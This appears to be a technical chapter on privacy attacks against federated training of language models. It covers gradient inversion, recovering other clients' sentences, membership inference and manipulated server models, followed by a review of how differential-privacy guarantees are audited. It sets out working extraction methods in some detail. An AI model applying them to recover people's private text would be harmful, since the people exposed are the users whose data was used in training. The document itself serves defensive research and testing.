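Someone who sees the updates during training can look for users' text before the model is finished. They can use gradient inversion to try to reconstruct the text from the updates, or a membership test to check only whether a client trained on a particular text. Neither attack requires the model to have memorised anything, because each client computes its update directly from the text. A server operator can attack a single client's update unless secure aggregation is used, in which case the operator sees only the sum of the clients' updates. Ordinary clients can often work out the same sum from the models they receive.

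### How an update carries its text

The earlier example of the word "chemotherapy" relied on the embedding table, whose rows change only for words the user typed. This works for models that have one table for reading words and another for predicting them. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) identified 866 of the 921 different tokens in 128 texts this way, with no false entries. GPT-2, Gemma and some small Llama models use the same table for both purposes. Training these models to predict one word also changes the scores of all the others, so almost every row changes. On GPT-2, the attack still found 875 of 906 tokens, but about four in five of the tokens it listed were wrong. Clients can also freeze the table, and their updates then contain no rows for it.

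Other layers still reveal the input. An attention layer, which lets the model relate words to one another, first multiplies a list of numbers for each token, $x_i$, by a matrix of parameters $W$. Let $\delta_i$ describe how the error would change with each result of that multiplication. The gradient for the matrix is then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = \sum_i x_i\,\delta_i^{\top}$$

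Every column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the inputs $x_i$. If each token's input had only three numbers and a client trained on two tokens, all the columns would lie in the plane containing those two inputs. The input for any other token would almost certainly lie outside that plane.

GPT-2 represents each token with 768 numbers (its hidden dimension), so a batch of 391 tokens leaves 377 dimensions unused. An attacker can compute the input for any word in the vocabulary and measure its distance from the span of the gradient's columns. A distance near zero suggests that the client used that word. With 768 tokens or more, the columns can fill the whole space, in which case every word passes the test. Larger models have more dimensions, so a single update can reveal more text.

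### Searching for text with the same gradient

The first attacks did not use this structure. Gradient matching, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts with random inputs $\tilde{x}$ and adjusts them until they produce nearly the same gradient as the observed one, $g$:

$$\min_{\tilde{x}}\ \lVert \nabla\mathcal{L}(\tilde{x}) - g \rVert^2$$

In *Learning To Invert*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) explain that this works for images because pixels can change gradually. For text, the attacker adjusts the numbers that represent each token and then picks the nearest real tokens. The result often contains the right words in the wrong order.

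LAMP, an attack from 2022, alternates between matching gradients and trying new word orders, and uses a language model to favour fluent sentences. *DAGER* (2024) reports that, with GPT-2, LAMP scored 73.3% on single short sentences but 8.9% on batches of eight. These are ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many words the original and the reconstruction share, regardless of order.

Tests of these attacks usually left the embedding table trainable and switched off dropout, a common technique that disables random parts of the network at each training step. Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, froze the table and turned dropout on. Their attack, GRAB, also solves for which parts were disabled. It recovered up to 92.9% of the text in the usual test settings. In the practical settings, it beat the best earlier attack by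 up to 48.5 percentage points.

In one example with two sentences in the batch, GRAB recovered "mary is shorter than five feet" in full and returned "was the child running to the car?" as "was running to the car the child?". The main tests used sentences of at most 27 words, and the attacker knew the length of each. So although freezing and dropout are easy ways to hinder the attack, a developer cannot rely on them to keep short texts private.

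### Testing every word against the gradient

*DAGER* used the unfilled dimensions to recover text exactly. The attack tests every word in the vocabulary against the gradient of the first attention layer to list the likely ones. It then builds sentences one word at a time, testing each extension against the gradient of the second attention layer. The inputs to that layer also depend on the preceding words, so a correct word in the wrong place usually fails the test.

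With Llama-2 7B, whose hidden dimension is 4,096, the attack scored at least 98% on batches of 128 short texts. With GPT-2 and film reviews, it scored 98% on batches of 32 but only 2.8% on batches of 64, which contain too many tokens for GPT-2's 768 hidden dimensions. BERT is harder to attack because each word's representation also depends on the words that follow it, so the attacker has to test complete sentences. Scores for batches of eight were between 37% and 74%.

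In federated averaging, a client usually takes several training steps before sending an update, so the update combines gradients from slightly different versions of the model. This hardly weakened the attack on GPT-2, which still scored 95.4% after ten passes over 16 texts. Multiplying the learning rate by five reduced the score to 84.2%.

The attack also scored 94% to 95% on LoRA updates with a rank of 256, four times the highest rank in the Enron audit by Mitchell and colleagues. The gradient of LoRA's input-side matrix spans at most as many dimensions as the LoRA rank. At a rank of 16, the gradient from several hundred tokens would span at most 16 dimensions, and the input for an individual word would generally lie outside that span. We can therefore infer little from this result about LoRA at low ranks.

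### Recovery from noisy gradients

A test that requires a distance of almost exactly zero fails when the gradient is slightly inaccurate. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces this test with a gradual search. The attack starts from random numbers for a token, moves them as close as possible to the spaces revealed by the first 15 layers, and then picks the nearest real word. Evidence that is too weak in one layer can add up across several.

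They fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on Wikipedia passages of 16 tokens and added Gaussian noise to every value in the gradient. The attacker knew the number of passages and their lengths. The table gives the ROUGE-1 scores:

| Standard deviation of the noise | 1 text | 2 texts | 4 texts | 8 texts | Effect on the model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.8% | 98.9% | 99.1% | 92.2% | None |
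| 0.00001 | 97.4% | 89.8% | 92.9% | 83.9% | Little |
| 0.00005 | 95.9% | 63.6% | 54.9% | 39.7% | Little |
| 0.0001 | 94.1% | 49.6% | 42.2% | 27.8% | Little |
| 0.001 | 71.1% | 38.1% | 27.8% | 19.4% | Little |

The last column comes from a separate experiment in which Kalikman and colleagues fine-tuned the same model to answer multiple-choice questions. Accuracy hardly changed until the noise exceeded 0.01, and it approached random guessing at 1. Developers could therefore have used ten times the highest noise in the table with little loss of accuracy, but the experiment didn't measure how much text the attack would recover at that level.

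Noise protected batches much better than single texts. The lowest scores may not reflect useful recovery, since LAMP scored between 10% and 23% on another model in the same paper with reconstructions that were mostly wrong. The earlier subspace test scored zero at every nonzero noise level. It also scored zero when clients stored their gradients with 16 bits per number, while the new attack still scored 94.5%. A tester who used only the earlier test would have concluded that rounding was enough to protect users.

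Kalikman and colleagues describe these as the first successful reconstructions in DP-defended federated learning. However, they did not clip the gradients, so the noise they added does not guarantee any epsilon. Even with a clipping norm of 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 would give a mu of 1,000 for a single update, which is practically no privacy protection. The attack works against small amounts of noise, but it does not contradict a DP guarantee.

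How much protection the noise gives depends on its standard deviation relative to the size of one user's contribution. McMahan and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.003 in 2017, which is only three times the highest value in the table, but in their average over 5,000 clipped updates it was as large as one user's entire contribution. In the Gemma experiment, the attacker saw one client's gradient at full size rather than scaled down in an average.

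An attacker can also prepare for a particular defence. Wu and colleagues trained a neural network to turn gradients back into text, using public examples to which they had applied the same noise. They attacked updates from single texts:

| Model under attack | Noise | Tokens recovered by gradient matching | Tokens recovered by the trained attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | 0 | 8.4% | 61.9% |
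| BERT classifier | 0.001 | 5.1% | 54.0% |
| Small next-word model | 0 | 74.1% | 89.6% |
| Small next-word model | 0.01 | 64.3% | 82.5% |

These percentages count only tokens in the correct position. For the next-word model, the attacker didn't need realistic examples, since training the attack on words drawn at random according to their frequency gave 90.3% at the same noise level.

### One client reconstructs the others' sentences

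Averaging over several clients combines many texts in one gradient, which should make each text harder to recover. The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues works on such an average. They call the attacker malicious in their abstract, but it is a client that follows the protocol and only analyses what it receives.

The server sends every client the model before and after each round. The client subtracts one from the other and divides by the learning rate to get the average gradient $G$. With $c$ clients in the round, it then removes its own gradient $G_{\text{own}}$:

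$$R = \frac{c\,G - G_{\text{own}}}{c-1}$$

This leaves the average over the other clients. Secure aggregation would not prevent the attack, which needs only the total that the protocol is designed to reveal.

The attacker lists the words in this average and combines them into candidate sentences. The search is guided by how fluent each sentence is and by the gradient of the table used for predicting words, which contains traces of the contexts in which each word appeared. The attacker computes the gradient that each candidate would have produced and checks whether it is present in the average at a consistent strength. Once a sentence passes, the attacker subtracts its gradient from the average, which makes the remaining sentences easier to find.

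In one experiment, four clients trained the small model Pythia-160M on 128 sentences from film reviews, each at most 16 tokens long. The first pass recovered 51 sentences exactly. Subtracting them exposed more, and seven more passes brought the total to 100, with no false ones. In a similar test on Enron emails, the recovered text included names, phone numbers and a postal address.

These 2,048 tokens were 2.7 times the model's hidden dimension, so the earlier subspace test could not have worked. The new attack uses a wider layer, where the limit depends on the number of different words rather than the number of tokens. The paper's headline figure is exact recovery of up to 80.2% of sentences from averages over up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. Recovery was higher in individual runs at 2.7 times the hidden dimension, reaching 96% for Enron emails and 91% for medical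 texts.

The result depends on several conditions:

- **Amount of text.** With 512 sentences instead of 128, the attack on Pythia-160M recovered only 8% of the film reviews, 9% of the emails and 15% of the medical texts. It made little difference whether the additional sentences came from more clients or from larger batches.
- **Length.** The attack recovered all the emails in a smaller test when it cut them off at 48 tokens. At 96 tokens, it recovered far fewer, and a third of the sentences it accepted were wrong.
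- **Type of model.** The full attack needs a design in which two parts of each layer process the same input side by side, as in Pythia and GPT-J. A reduced version for GPT-2 accepted 57 sentences across all tests, of which 38 were correct.
- **Local steps.** Recovery stayed the same across 20 combinations of local steps and learning rates.
- **Clipping.** The attack still recovered 100 of 128 sentences. Clipping shortens a gradient without changing its direction, and the attacker estimates the strength of each sentence anyway.
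- **Noise.** Exact recovery fell to zero at every level tested.

A few organisations that jointly fine-tune a model could meet these conditions. A training round for a phone keyboard uses far more text, drawn from thousands of phones, and a much smaller model, so this attack would probably recover nothing.

The attack's failure to recover any text under noise is less reassuring than it looks, because the attack accepts a sentence only if its gradient matches very closely. The subspace test was similarly strict, and it failed under noise until Kalikman and colleagues replaced it. Recovery also fell to zero when the server used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each parameter's change, but Shrikanth and colleagues warn that an attack designed for Adam might still succeed.

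The comparison with older attacks also needs care. Those attacks recovered no exact sentences, even from small batches. But the subspace test cannot detect the last token of a text, because the model predicts that token but never uses it as an input. A reconstruction missing only that token therefore counted as a failure.

### Testing whether a client used a particular text

If the attacker already has a text and wants to know only whether a client used it, the same geometry gives a simple test. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models*, call theirs ProjRes. The server's operator feeds the text $x$ through the model to get its internal representation $f(x)$, and projects that onto the space $S$ spanned by the client's gradient. The score adds up the absolute differences between the two:

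$$r = \lVert f(x) - \mathrm{proj}_S f(x) \rVert_1$$

A score below about 0.01 indicates that the text was in the client's batch. The attacker needs one update from one round and does not have to train any other model.

Deng and colleagues simulated 30 clients with 16 texts per batch and attacked four models with up to 14 billion parameters. The AUC for distinguishing texts in the batches from other texts was 1.00 for two collections of short texts, 0.88 to 0.94 for short business reviews and 0.73 to 0.87 for long film reviews. Each AUC comes from only 100 texts inside the batches and 100 outside. None of seven earlier attacks exceeded 0.75. The attack on BERT worked as well after one pass through the data as after 400, because it doesn't rely on memorisation.

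The number of clients made no difference either, because the operator attacks a single client's update. Secure aggregation would hide that update from the operator. Deng and colleagues consider its overhead too high for large language models and did not test it.

Large batches offered little protection when clients trained many parameters. On Qwen2.5-14B, the AUC stayed at 1.00 for batches of up to 64 texts. With 1,024 texts, it was still 0.96 for LoRA but 0.64 for adapters, which are small extra layers inserted into the model. The LoRA matrices had a rank of 2,560, forty times the highest rank in the Enron audit, so these figures are again weak evidence about LoRA at low ranks.

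For the noise tests, Deng and colleagues used BERT, batches of 16 short texts and a clipping norm of 1. The fourth column gives the highest AUC that DP would allow for one update if the client clipped each text's gradient separately and added the noise to their sum:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Mu for one text | Measured AUC | Highest AUC allowed | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 91.2% |
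| 0.01 | 100 | 0.86 | Almost 1.00 | 84.1% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.52 | Almost 1.00 | 51.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 50.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 55.7% |

These results don't support the abstract's claim that the attack remains effective under strong differential privacy. The attack worked well only at a noise level of 0.01, where the guarantee is worthless. At 0.1 it did little better than guessing, although the guarantee would still have allowed a nearly perfect attack. Only noise levels of about 1 and above meaningfully limit all possible attacks.

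By then the model was useless, since guessing gives 50% accuracy on a task with two possible answers. Accuracy fell partly because there were so few clients. An average over 30 clients retains much more of the noise than an average over thousands.

Larger batches were sometimes easier to attack. At a noise level of 0.01, the AUC was 0.996 for batches of four but only 0.55 for single texts. A tester should therefore try several batch sizes instead of assuming that one text per batch is the worst case.

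### Which defences carry a guarantee

Clipping followed by noise is the only defence here that limits what any attacker can reconstruct from the data it covers. The earlier limit for a planted secret also applies, with a mu that covers everything the attacker saw about the text. At a mu of 10, the limit on the attacker's chance of reconstructing a text is above 99.99%, even if the attacker would otherwise have a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing it, so any protection at that level depends on the attacker's lack of skill.

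Two recent defences add no noise and so avoid the accuracy loss it causes. *FISGuard* (Jiang and Shen, 2026) presents one designed specifically against ProjRes. Before training, the developers use public text to choose the input matrix of the added layers, then freeze it so that clients train only the output side. The remaining gradients completely fill the small space they lie in, so every text appears to belong to the batch. The AUC of ProjRes fell to about 0.5 in most settings, and the models performed almost as well as before. But the gradients still depend on the private text, so a different attack may be able to use them.

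*Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces GHOST, which replaces each token before training with one that has a different meaning but produces similar values inside the model. The strongest attacks recovered fewer than 2% of the original tokens. GHOST also resisted attackers who knew exactly how it worked, which is better evidence than a test with standard attacks alone. But GHOST chooses replacements that preserve what the model learns from the original text, and no epsilon limits how much they reveal about that text.

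| Defence | Result in the tests | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping and noise | Small noise failed against several attacks; larger noise stopped those tried | A limit on every attack, useful only if mu is small |
| Secure aggregation | Not tested directly, but removes the single updates that most attacks need | Hides single updates, but not their sum |
| Clipping alone | No effect on the recovery of other clients' sentences | None |
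| Frozen embedding table and dropout | GRAB still recovered much of the text | None |
| Sending only the largest 0.1% of gradient values | ProjRes still reached an AUC of 0.61 to 0.78 for batches of up to four; accuracy fell by 9.75 points | None |
| Frozen input matrix | ProjRes close to guessing in most settings | None |
| Replacing tokens | Fewer than 2% of tokens recovered | None |

A defence without a guarantee may work only until someone designs an attack for it. Developers once thought that sending only the largest gradient values was a good compromise between privacy and accuracy. When Wu and colleagues kept 1% of the values in updates from BERT, gradient matching recovered 5.7% of tokens, but their trained attack recovered 58.9%.

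### Servers and clients that break the protocol

All the attacks described so far use updates from honest training. Wu and colleagues note that a dishonest server can also design the model parameters it sends to clients so that it can recover their texts exactly, even from large batches.

The gradient for a unit in the network is a weighted sum of the inputs, in which any input that does not activate the unit has a weight of zero. If the server sets the parameters so that only one text in the batch activates a particular unit, the gradient for that unit contains only that text's representation. Adding more texts to the batch then gives much less protection.

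Secure aggregation doesn't solve this problem by itself. A server could send Alice the normal model and everyone else a model that produces updates of zero, and the sum would be Alice's update. It could also group Alice with fake clients, as Hartmann and Kairouz described. Checking that all clients receive the same model would prevent the first attack but not the second.

Kalikman and colleagues point out that clients may be able to detect a manipulated model if they can inspect it, but whether they would notice in practice is less certain. Feng, Chegne and colleagues note that the designers of one such attack on GPT-2 did not test it against active detection. A tester therefore has to include deliberately manipulated models, because a low recovery rate with an unmanipulated model does not show how much text a dishonest server could recover.

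Noise protects Alice from such a server only if each device adds the full amount itself. The device also has to limit how often it takes part, since a dishonest server could keep requesting updates.

Dishonest clients have fewer options. Someone who controls 28 of the 32 clients in a round could subtract those 28 updates from the combined update and attack the average of the remaining four. The experiment that exposed 100 of 128 sentences also used four clients. A client can also send manipulated data, as the rogue phone in CANIFE does. Central noise protects against both attacks if the server is honest, because the server adds it before any client receives the new model.

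## Why measured leakage and the formal bound differ

A measured epsilon is usually lower than the formal bound, sometimes by a large factor. For the final Stack Overflow model with the least noise, the estimate was 1.97 and the bound was 300. The model may leak less than the bound because the attacker sees less than the proof allows, the data is less revealing than the worst case, or the accounting overstates the leakage. The gap may also arise because the attack is weak or the tester runs too few trials, in which case the model may leak more than measured. A tester can separate these explanations by changing one condition at a time and measuring again.

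### Six attackers of increasing strength

Nasr, Song and colleagues (*Adversary Instantiation*, 2021) tested DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), the standard algorithm for DP training in a data centre. DP-SGD clips each example's gradient separately and adds noise at every training step. In each trial, the attacker supplied two datasets that differed in one example, the trainer picked one at random and trained on it, and the attacker guessed which. The researchers ran most attacks 1,000 times, on small networks for images and shopping records.

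| What the attacker sees | What the attacker controls | Lower bound on epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the final model | Nothing; the extra example is an ordinary one | 0.31 at a formal epsilon of 4 (photos) |
| The final model | One example, crafted to be easy to detect | Higher than for an ordinary example |
| All intermediate models | One crafted example | 0.25 at a formal epsilon of 2 (shopping records) |
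| All intermediate models | A new crafted example at every step | 0.37 at a formal epsilon of 2 (shopping records) |
| All intermediate models | The gradient itself | Higher than for any crafted example |
| All intermediate models | The gradient and the whole dataset | 3.6 at a formal epsilon of 4 |

The weakest attacker reached less than a tenth of the bound, and the strongest reached nine tenths. When the attacker could choose only one example, seeing the intermediate models helped only slightly. Choosing the gradient helped more, and a federated client can do this by tampering with its training program.

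For the last row, the attacker picked examples that the untrained model already labelled correctly, so they produced almost no gradient. The attacker also set the learning rate to zero, which kept the noise from changing the model. The proof covers every dataset and setting, including ones like these that nobody would use to train a model.

### Ordinary data against a worst-case dataset

It is unclear how much the artificial dataset contributed to that 3.6, because the 2021 paper describes the improvement over ordinary data as significant in its results section and marginal in its conclusion. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) returned to the question with a better audit in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*. They planted a gradient that was zero except in one parameter, where it had the full clipping norm. At every step, they measured how far the noisy update pointed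 in that direction, with and without the planted gradient, so a single training run gave thousands of scores. They measured the leakage of one step and calculated the total by composition, as CANIFE does.

At a formal epsilon of 8, the same attack gave these lower bounds:

| Statistical method | Photos | Shopping records | Random pixels and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct epsilon formula, Clopper-Pearson limits | 3.63 | 3.25 | 4.09 |
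| Exact error curve of the algorithm, Clopper-Pearson limits | 5.80 | 6.40 | 7.14 |
| Exact error curve of the algorithm, Bayesian limits | 7.09 | 6.94 | 7.12 |

With the Bayesian limits, the results were almost the same for real and random data. Ordinary data therefore offer little extra protection from an attacker who sees every update and controls a gradient. A tester can make the same comparison by repeating an audit on random data. If the result stays the same, the private data do not explain the gap between measured leakage and the formal bound.

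The choice of statistics mattered far more, nearly doubling the measured epsilon on the photos. These figures are somewhat too high because Nasr and colleagues chose the thresholds using a method that Dorseuil and colleagues later corrected.

### When only the final model is visible

In the same study, Nasr and colleagues trained 1,000 models with a canary image and 1,000 without, and looked only at the finished models. At a formal epsilon of 8, the lower bound was about 1.6 for their most accurate photo classifier, much lower for the less accurate models, and zero for random data. The data and the model matter a great deal here because this attacker has to rely on what the model learned.

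A stronger attacker may still need only the final model. Suppose someone contributes to $k$ of $T$ rounds and each time pushes one parameter in the same direction by the full clipping norm. Nothing else affects that parameter except independent noise in every round. The final value then contains $k$ pushes and the noise of all $T$ rounds, so

$$\mu_{\text{final}} = \frac{k}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}, \qquad \mu_{\text{all}} = \frac{\sqrt{k}}{\sigma}$$

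where $\mu_{\text{all}}$ applies to an attacker who sees every round and knows which ones to look at. The ratio between them is $\sqrt{k/T}$. Hiding the intermediate models therefore helps a great deal if a client joins only one round, as in the Stack Overflow experiment, but does nothing for a client that joins every round.

Recent audits confirm that final models can leak almost as much as the proof allows. *Beyond Membership* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of audit. In a black-box audit, the attacker plants examples before training and observes how the finished model responds to them. In a hidden-state audit, the attacker also sees only the final model but can interfere during training. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) developed a hidden-state audit in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*. In its main attack, a planted gradient changes one parameter,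 and the tester measures how far that parameter has moved by the end of training. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) describe the results as nearly tight in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*.

An attacker can also exploit the model's initial parameters. The proof holds for any initial parameters, so Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, crafted the worst ones they could find. Their audits needed access only to the final model. At a formal epsilon of 10, they measured an epsilon of 7.21 for handwritten digits and 6.95 for photos when the dataset had 1,000 records. On the full datasets, they measured 6.48 and 4.96.

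A developer who relies on intermediate models staying hidden should therefore check how often one client can join, who can alter updates, and where the initial parameters came from. The audit should give the attacker every ability that the system does not prevent.

### Checking the accounting

Privacy accounting alone can create a large gap between measured leakage and the formal bound. For an accurate neural network, adding up the epsilons of all training steps gives a bound above 10,000, while modern composition methods give one below 10 for the same training. A tester should first recalculate the bound with the tightest method available, which requires no attack.

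The next check is an audit with the strongest attacker the proof covers. In the 2021 experiment, this attacker reached 3.6 against a formal bound of 4, so no correct proof with the same assumptions could have lowered the bound by more than about a tenth. Lowering it further would require a new assumption, such as a limit on what the attacker sees.

Annamalai and colleagues identify the lack of tight proofs for some sampling schemes as one of the main obstacles to tighter audits. Modi and colleagues note that developers often shuffle the data and go through it in batches, but calculate epsilon as if every step had drawn its examples independently. The privacy proof for independent sampling does not cover shuffled batches, so the stated epsilon may even be too low.

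### Checking the attack and the number of trials

The weakest attacker's lower bound of 0.31 is low largely because the test used few trials. The attack detected 1.7% of the planted examples at a false positive rate of 0.2%, which gives a point estimate of $\ln(0.017/0.002)$, or 2.1. With 1,000 trials on each side, the confidence limits reduce this to 0.31. With 100,000 trials on each side and the same error rates, the lower bound would be about 1.95. A tester should therefore report the point estimate, the lower bound and the highest value that an error-free attack could have reached. If the lower bound is far below the point estimate, more trials will help narrow the gap.

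A tester can check whether the attack itself is too weak by running it on a model trained without noise. Nasr and colleagues did this with their final-model attack on the photo classifier. With clipping alone, they measured values between 23.4 and 41.0, depending on the clipping norm, out of a possible 44.0. The attack could find the canary, so the noise probably caused much of the drop to 1.6.

An attack that fails this check is useless, but one that passes may still handle noise poorly, as the subspace test for gradient inversion does. The choice of canary can also hide leakage, as it did in the Enron audit.

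Modi and colleagues built a training method that makes many existing attacks fail. Once per pass through the data, it drops a few examples with unusually large gradients from each class. They prove that dropping these examples does not change the formal bound. An example's gradient depends only on the example and the already noisy model, so two datasets that differed in one example before filtering still differ in at most one afterwards. The proof requires an algorithm that treats all examples alike regardless of order, which excludes DP-FTRL, the method used to train Google's keyboard models.

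At a formal epsilon of 10, the filter changed the measurements as follows, with 200 models on each side:

| Data and canary | Measured epsilon without filter | With filter | Accuracy without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos, image in the least common direction | 2.93 | 0 | 71.0% | 70.9% |
| Digits, image in the least common direction | 3.46 | 0 | 98.6% | 97.9% |
| Digits, image altered to mislead the model | 3.03 | 0 | 98.6% | 97.8% |
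| Digits, ordinary image with a wrong label | 2.45 | 0.69 | 98.6% | 97.9% |

Modi and colleagues leave open whether the filtered models leak much less than the bound allows or these tests cannot detect the leakage. They also tried to design an image that would escape the filter, but the filter removed it early in training.

Attackers who could choose gradients had more success. In one attack, they planted 500 gradients in one direction and 600 slightly shorter ones in the opposite direction, so that the two groups cancelled out. The filter removed only the longer ones and exposed the rest, which raised the measured epsilon from 4.43 to 27.26. This does not contradict the formal bound of 10, which covers one example rather than hundreds. But testing with only the image canaries would have made the defence look almost perfect.

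### Bounds for a narrower goal

Sometimes a developer cares less about whether an attacker can tell that Alice took part than about whether the attacker can recover her account number. As with the nine-digit secrets discussed earlier, the same epsilon gives a much stronger guarantee against this harder task. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, derive limits for such goals from the attacker's chance of success without the model. If this chance is $p$ for one target, whatever the attacker guesses, the chance with the model is at most

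$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}-1+1/p} + \delta$$

Under DP, the odds can grow by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, and the fraction expresses that limit as a probability. The formula also covers approximate matches, because $p$ can be the chance of a guess that is close enough. It assumes that the stated epsilon and delta bound the effect of replacing Alice's data with any other data.

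Suppose Alice's account number consists of ten random digits and nobody else typed it. An attacker with one guess has a $p$ of $10^{-10}$. At an epsilon of 10, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 22,026, so $e^{\varepsilon}p$ is about 0.0000022. Adding a delta of $10^{-6}$ brings the limit to about 0.0000032, or one in 310,000.

The protection shrinks quickly if the attacker has an easier task:

| Task | Chance without the model | Limit at epsilon 5 | Limit at epsilon 10 | Limit at epsilon 20 |
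|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess all ten digits in one attempt | $10^{-10}$ | 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 4.6% |
| Guess all ten digits in 1,000 attempts | $10^{-7}$ | 0.0016% | 0.22% | 98% |
| Guess the last four digits, knowing the first six | $10^{-4}$ | 1.5% | 69% | Almost 100% |

Few real secrets are as random as this account number. Swanberg and colleagues calculated the largest epsilon that keeps an attacker's advantage at 5% or less for the most easily guessed secret of each kind. The advantage is the increase in the attacker's chance of guessing the secret, divided by the largest possible increase. The limit was 17.8 for nine random digits, 2.37 for names in Enron emails, and 0.25 for nine-digit passwords. Many people use 123456789 as a password, so an attacker needs little help to guess it. A test with random numbers alone would greatly underestimate the risk to these people.

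They also fine-tuned GPT-2 with 100 planted secrets, each chosen from ten possible tokens, and attacked the final model. At an epsilon of 10, the attack did much worse than an ideal attack on a simple release with Gaussian noise. For evenly distributed secrets, the ideal attack came very close to the limit, so a loose limit does not explain that gap. For passwords and names, even the ideal attack fell short of the limit, so there is some room for tighter proofs.

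These limits hold only if the targets' secrets are independent of one another and the value of $p$ is realistic. A developer who assumes phone numbers are random when the attacker knows the area code will get a limit that is far too low.

### Equal epsilon, different memorisation

Two models with the same formal epsilon can memorise very different amounts. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the older models GPT-2 and Llama-2 many times with different batch sizes, step counts and learning rates. They adjusted the noise so that every run had the same epsilon and delta, and kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best improvement in prediction.

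Researchers trained Llama-2 models on invented author profiles, then asked them which genre each author wrote in. At an epsilon of 8, some models named the right genre for more than 80% of the authors, while others had learned almost none of the genres. The spread between models grew with epsilon, model size and the amount of data, and it was much larger than the random variation between repeated runs. The widest spread, at an epsilon of 8, occurred on a dataset that the researchers had expanded fourfold by paraphrasing. The privacy guarantee covered single examples, so it was weaker for facts repeated across several paraphrases.

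The formal bound still holds for all these models. It limits the worst leakage that a training procedure can cause, and models trained with different settings can fall below that limit by different amounts. The learning rate, for instance, isn't used to calculate epsilon, yet it had the largest effect on memorisation. In the author experiment, doubling it had about 1.4 times the effect of doubling the number of steps and 2.3 times the effect of doubling the batch size.

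Hu and colleagues turn these results into rules for choosing between settings with the same epsilon:

- If one setting has a lower or equal value for all three quantities, prefer it.
- If the learning rate and the total number of examples processed are equal, prefer larger batches and fewer steps. For example, 500 steps with 512 examples each are better than 1,000 steps with 256.
- If the learning rate multiplied by the number of examples processed is equal, prefer the lower learning rate and train for longer.

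Among the remaining models that predict well enough, they choose the one that predicts worst. The models chosen this way memorised considerably less than those with the best predictions. This procedure conflicts with the usual advice for DP training, which favours large batches, high learning rates and many steps because they improve accuracy. The rules also mean the developer doesn't have to measure memorisation on private data for every candidate, which would itself use up some privacy.

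A standard audit may not reveal these differences. Hu and colleagues audited their models with Panda and colleagues' canaries and found that measured epsilon had a correlation of only −0.13 with memorisation, but −0.71 with the quality of the predictions. They could not tell whether the audit was too weak or whether the true leakage of the final model differs from memorisation of facts. Either way, developers can infer little from a good audit result at an epsilon of 8 about another model with the same or even a smaller epsilon if the training settings differ. Developers should test the model they intend to release by prompting it for the kind of secret they want to protect.

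### The dispute over large epsilons

Some researchers accept a large epsilon if attacks on the model fail. Carlini and colleagues argued in their work on exposure that language models with an epsilon of 100,000 might be safe in practice. This view has support, since Swanberg and colleagues report that training with epsilons between 100 and a billion has defeated the best reconstruction attacks of the time. A smaller epsilon also requires more noise, which makes predictions worse, as it did in the Stack Overflow experiment.

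Nasr and colleagues reject this reasoning in their 2021 paper. Their strongest attackers succeeded about as often as the formal bound allows, so a large epsilon can correspond to real leakage. They note that attackers in federated learning may see every intermediate model and choose their own gradients. They accept that known attacks fall short of the bound when attackers see only the final model, but someone could still find a stronger attack.

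Modi and colleagues want developers to lower the measured epsilon as well as the formal one. They describe the measured epsilon as the model's vulnerability to the current set of attacks, and expect it to change as auditors invent new tests. They think publishing defences that pass today's audits gives auditors a reason to build better audits and theorists a reason to look for new proofs.

Opponents can point to defences that passed the tests available at the time but leaked under later attacks. HAMP, a training method without a formal guarantee, is designed to conceal whether an example was in the training data by hiding how confident the model is. A later attack used only the predicted labels and detected 28.5% of planted examples at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Modi and colleagues reproduced this result and reduced the figure to 0.95% with their own filter, but their gradient attacks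 exposed weaknesses in the filter too.

Bounds for narrower goals partly solve this problem. A developer who wants to protect random account numbers can justify an epsilon of 10 with a proof instead of relying on failed attacks. But Swanberg and colleagues warn that their bounds could create false confidence and should not become a general excuse for weaker protection. The same model may also contain common passwords, for which an epsilon of 10 guarantees almost no protection.

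Relying on audits alone is riskier when a company distributes its model. Anyone who has the weights can attack them years later with methods that no current audit includes, and the company cannot add noise after release. An audit supports a large epsilon better when the company keeps control of the model and can withdraw it. A small epsilon does not replace an audit, because the proof may cover single messages instead of people, or the code may contain a bug.

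### Reading the bound and the measurement together

Before comparing measured leakage with the formal bound, the tester should check that both use the same privacy unit, delta and definition of neighbouring datasets, and note whether the measurement is an estimate or a valid lower bound.

In the table below, a formal bound is "low" if it rules out the attack that worries the developer, and "high" if it doesn't. A measurement is "high" if it shows leakage that would make the attack succeed too often.

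| Formal bound | Measurement | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The result agrees with the guarantee | Rely on the bound for attacks nobody has tried, and check that it covers whole people |
| Low | High | The guarantee, the code or the audit is wrong | Repeat the audit with a valid lower bound and fresh canaries; if the result stays above the bound, withdraw the guarantee and look for the fault |
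| High | Low | The model may leak little, or the test may have missed the leakage | Check trials, attack, access and accounting; calculate a bound for the specific secret; limit any claim to the attacks tried |
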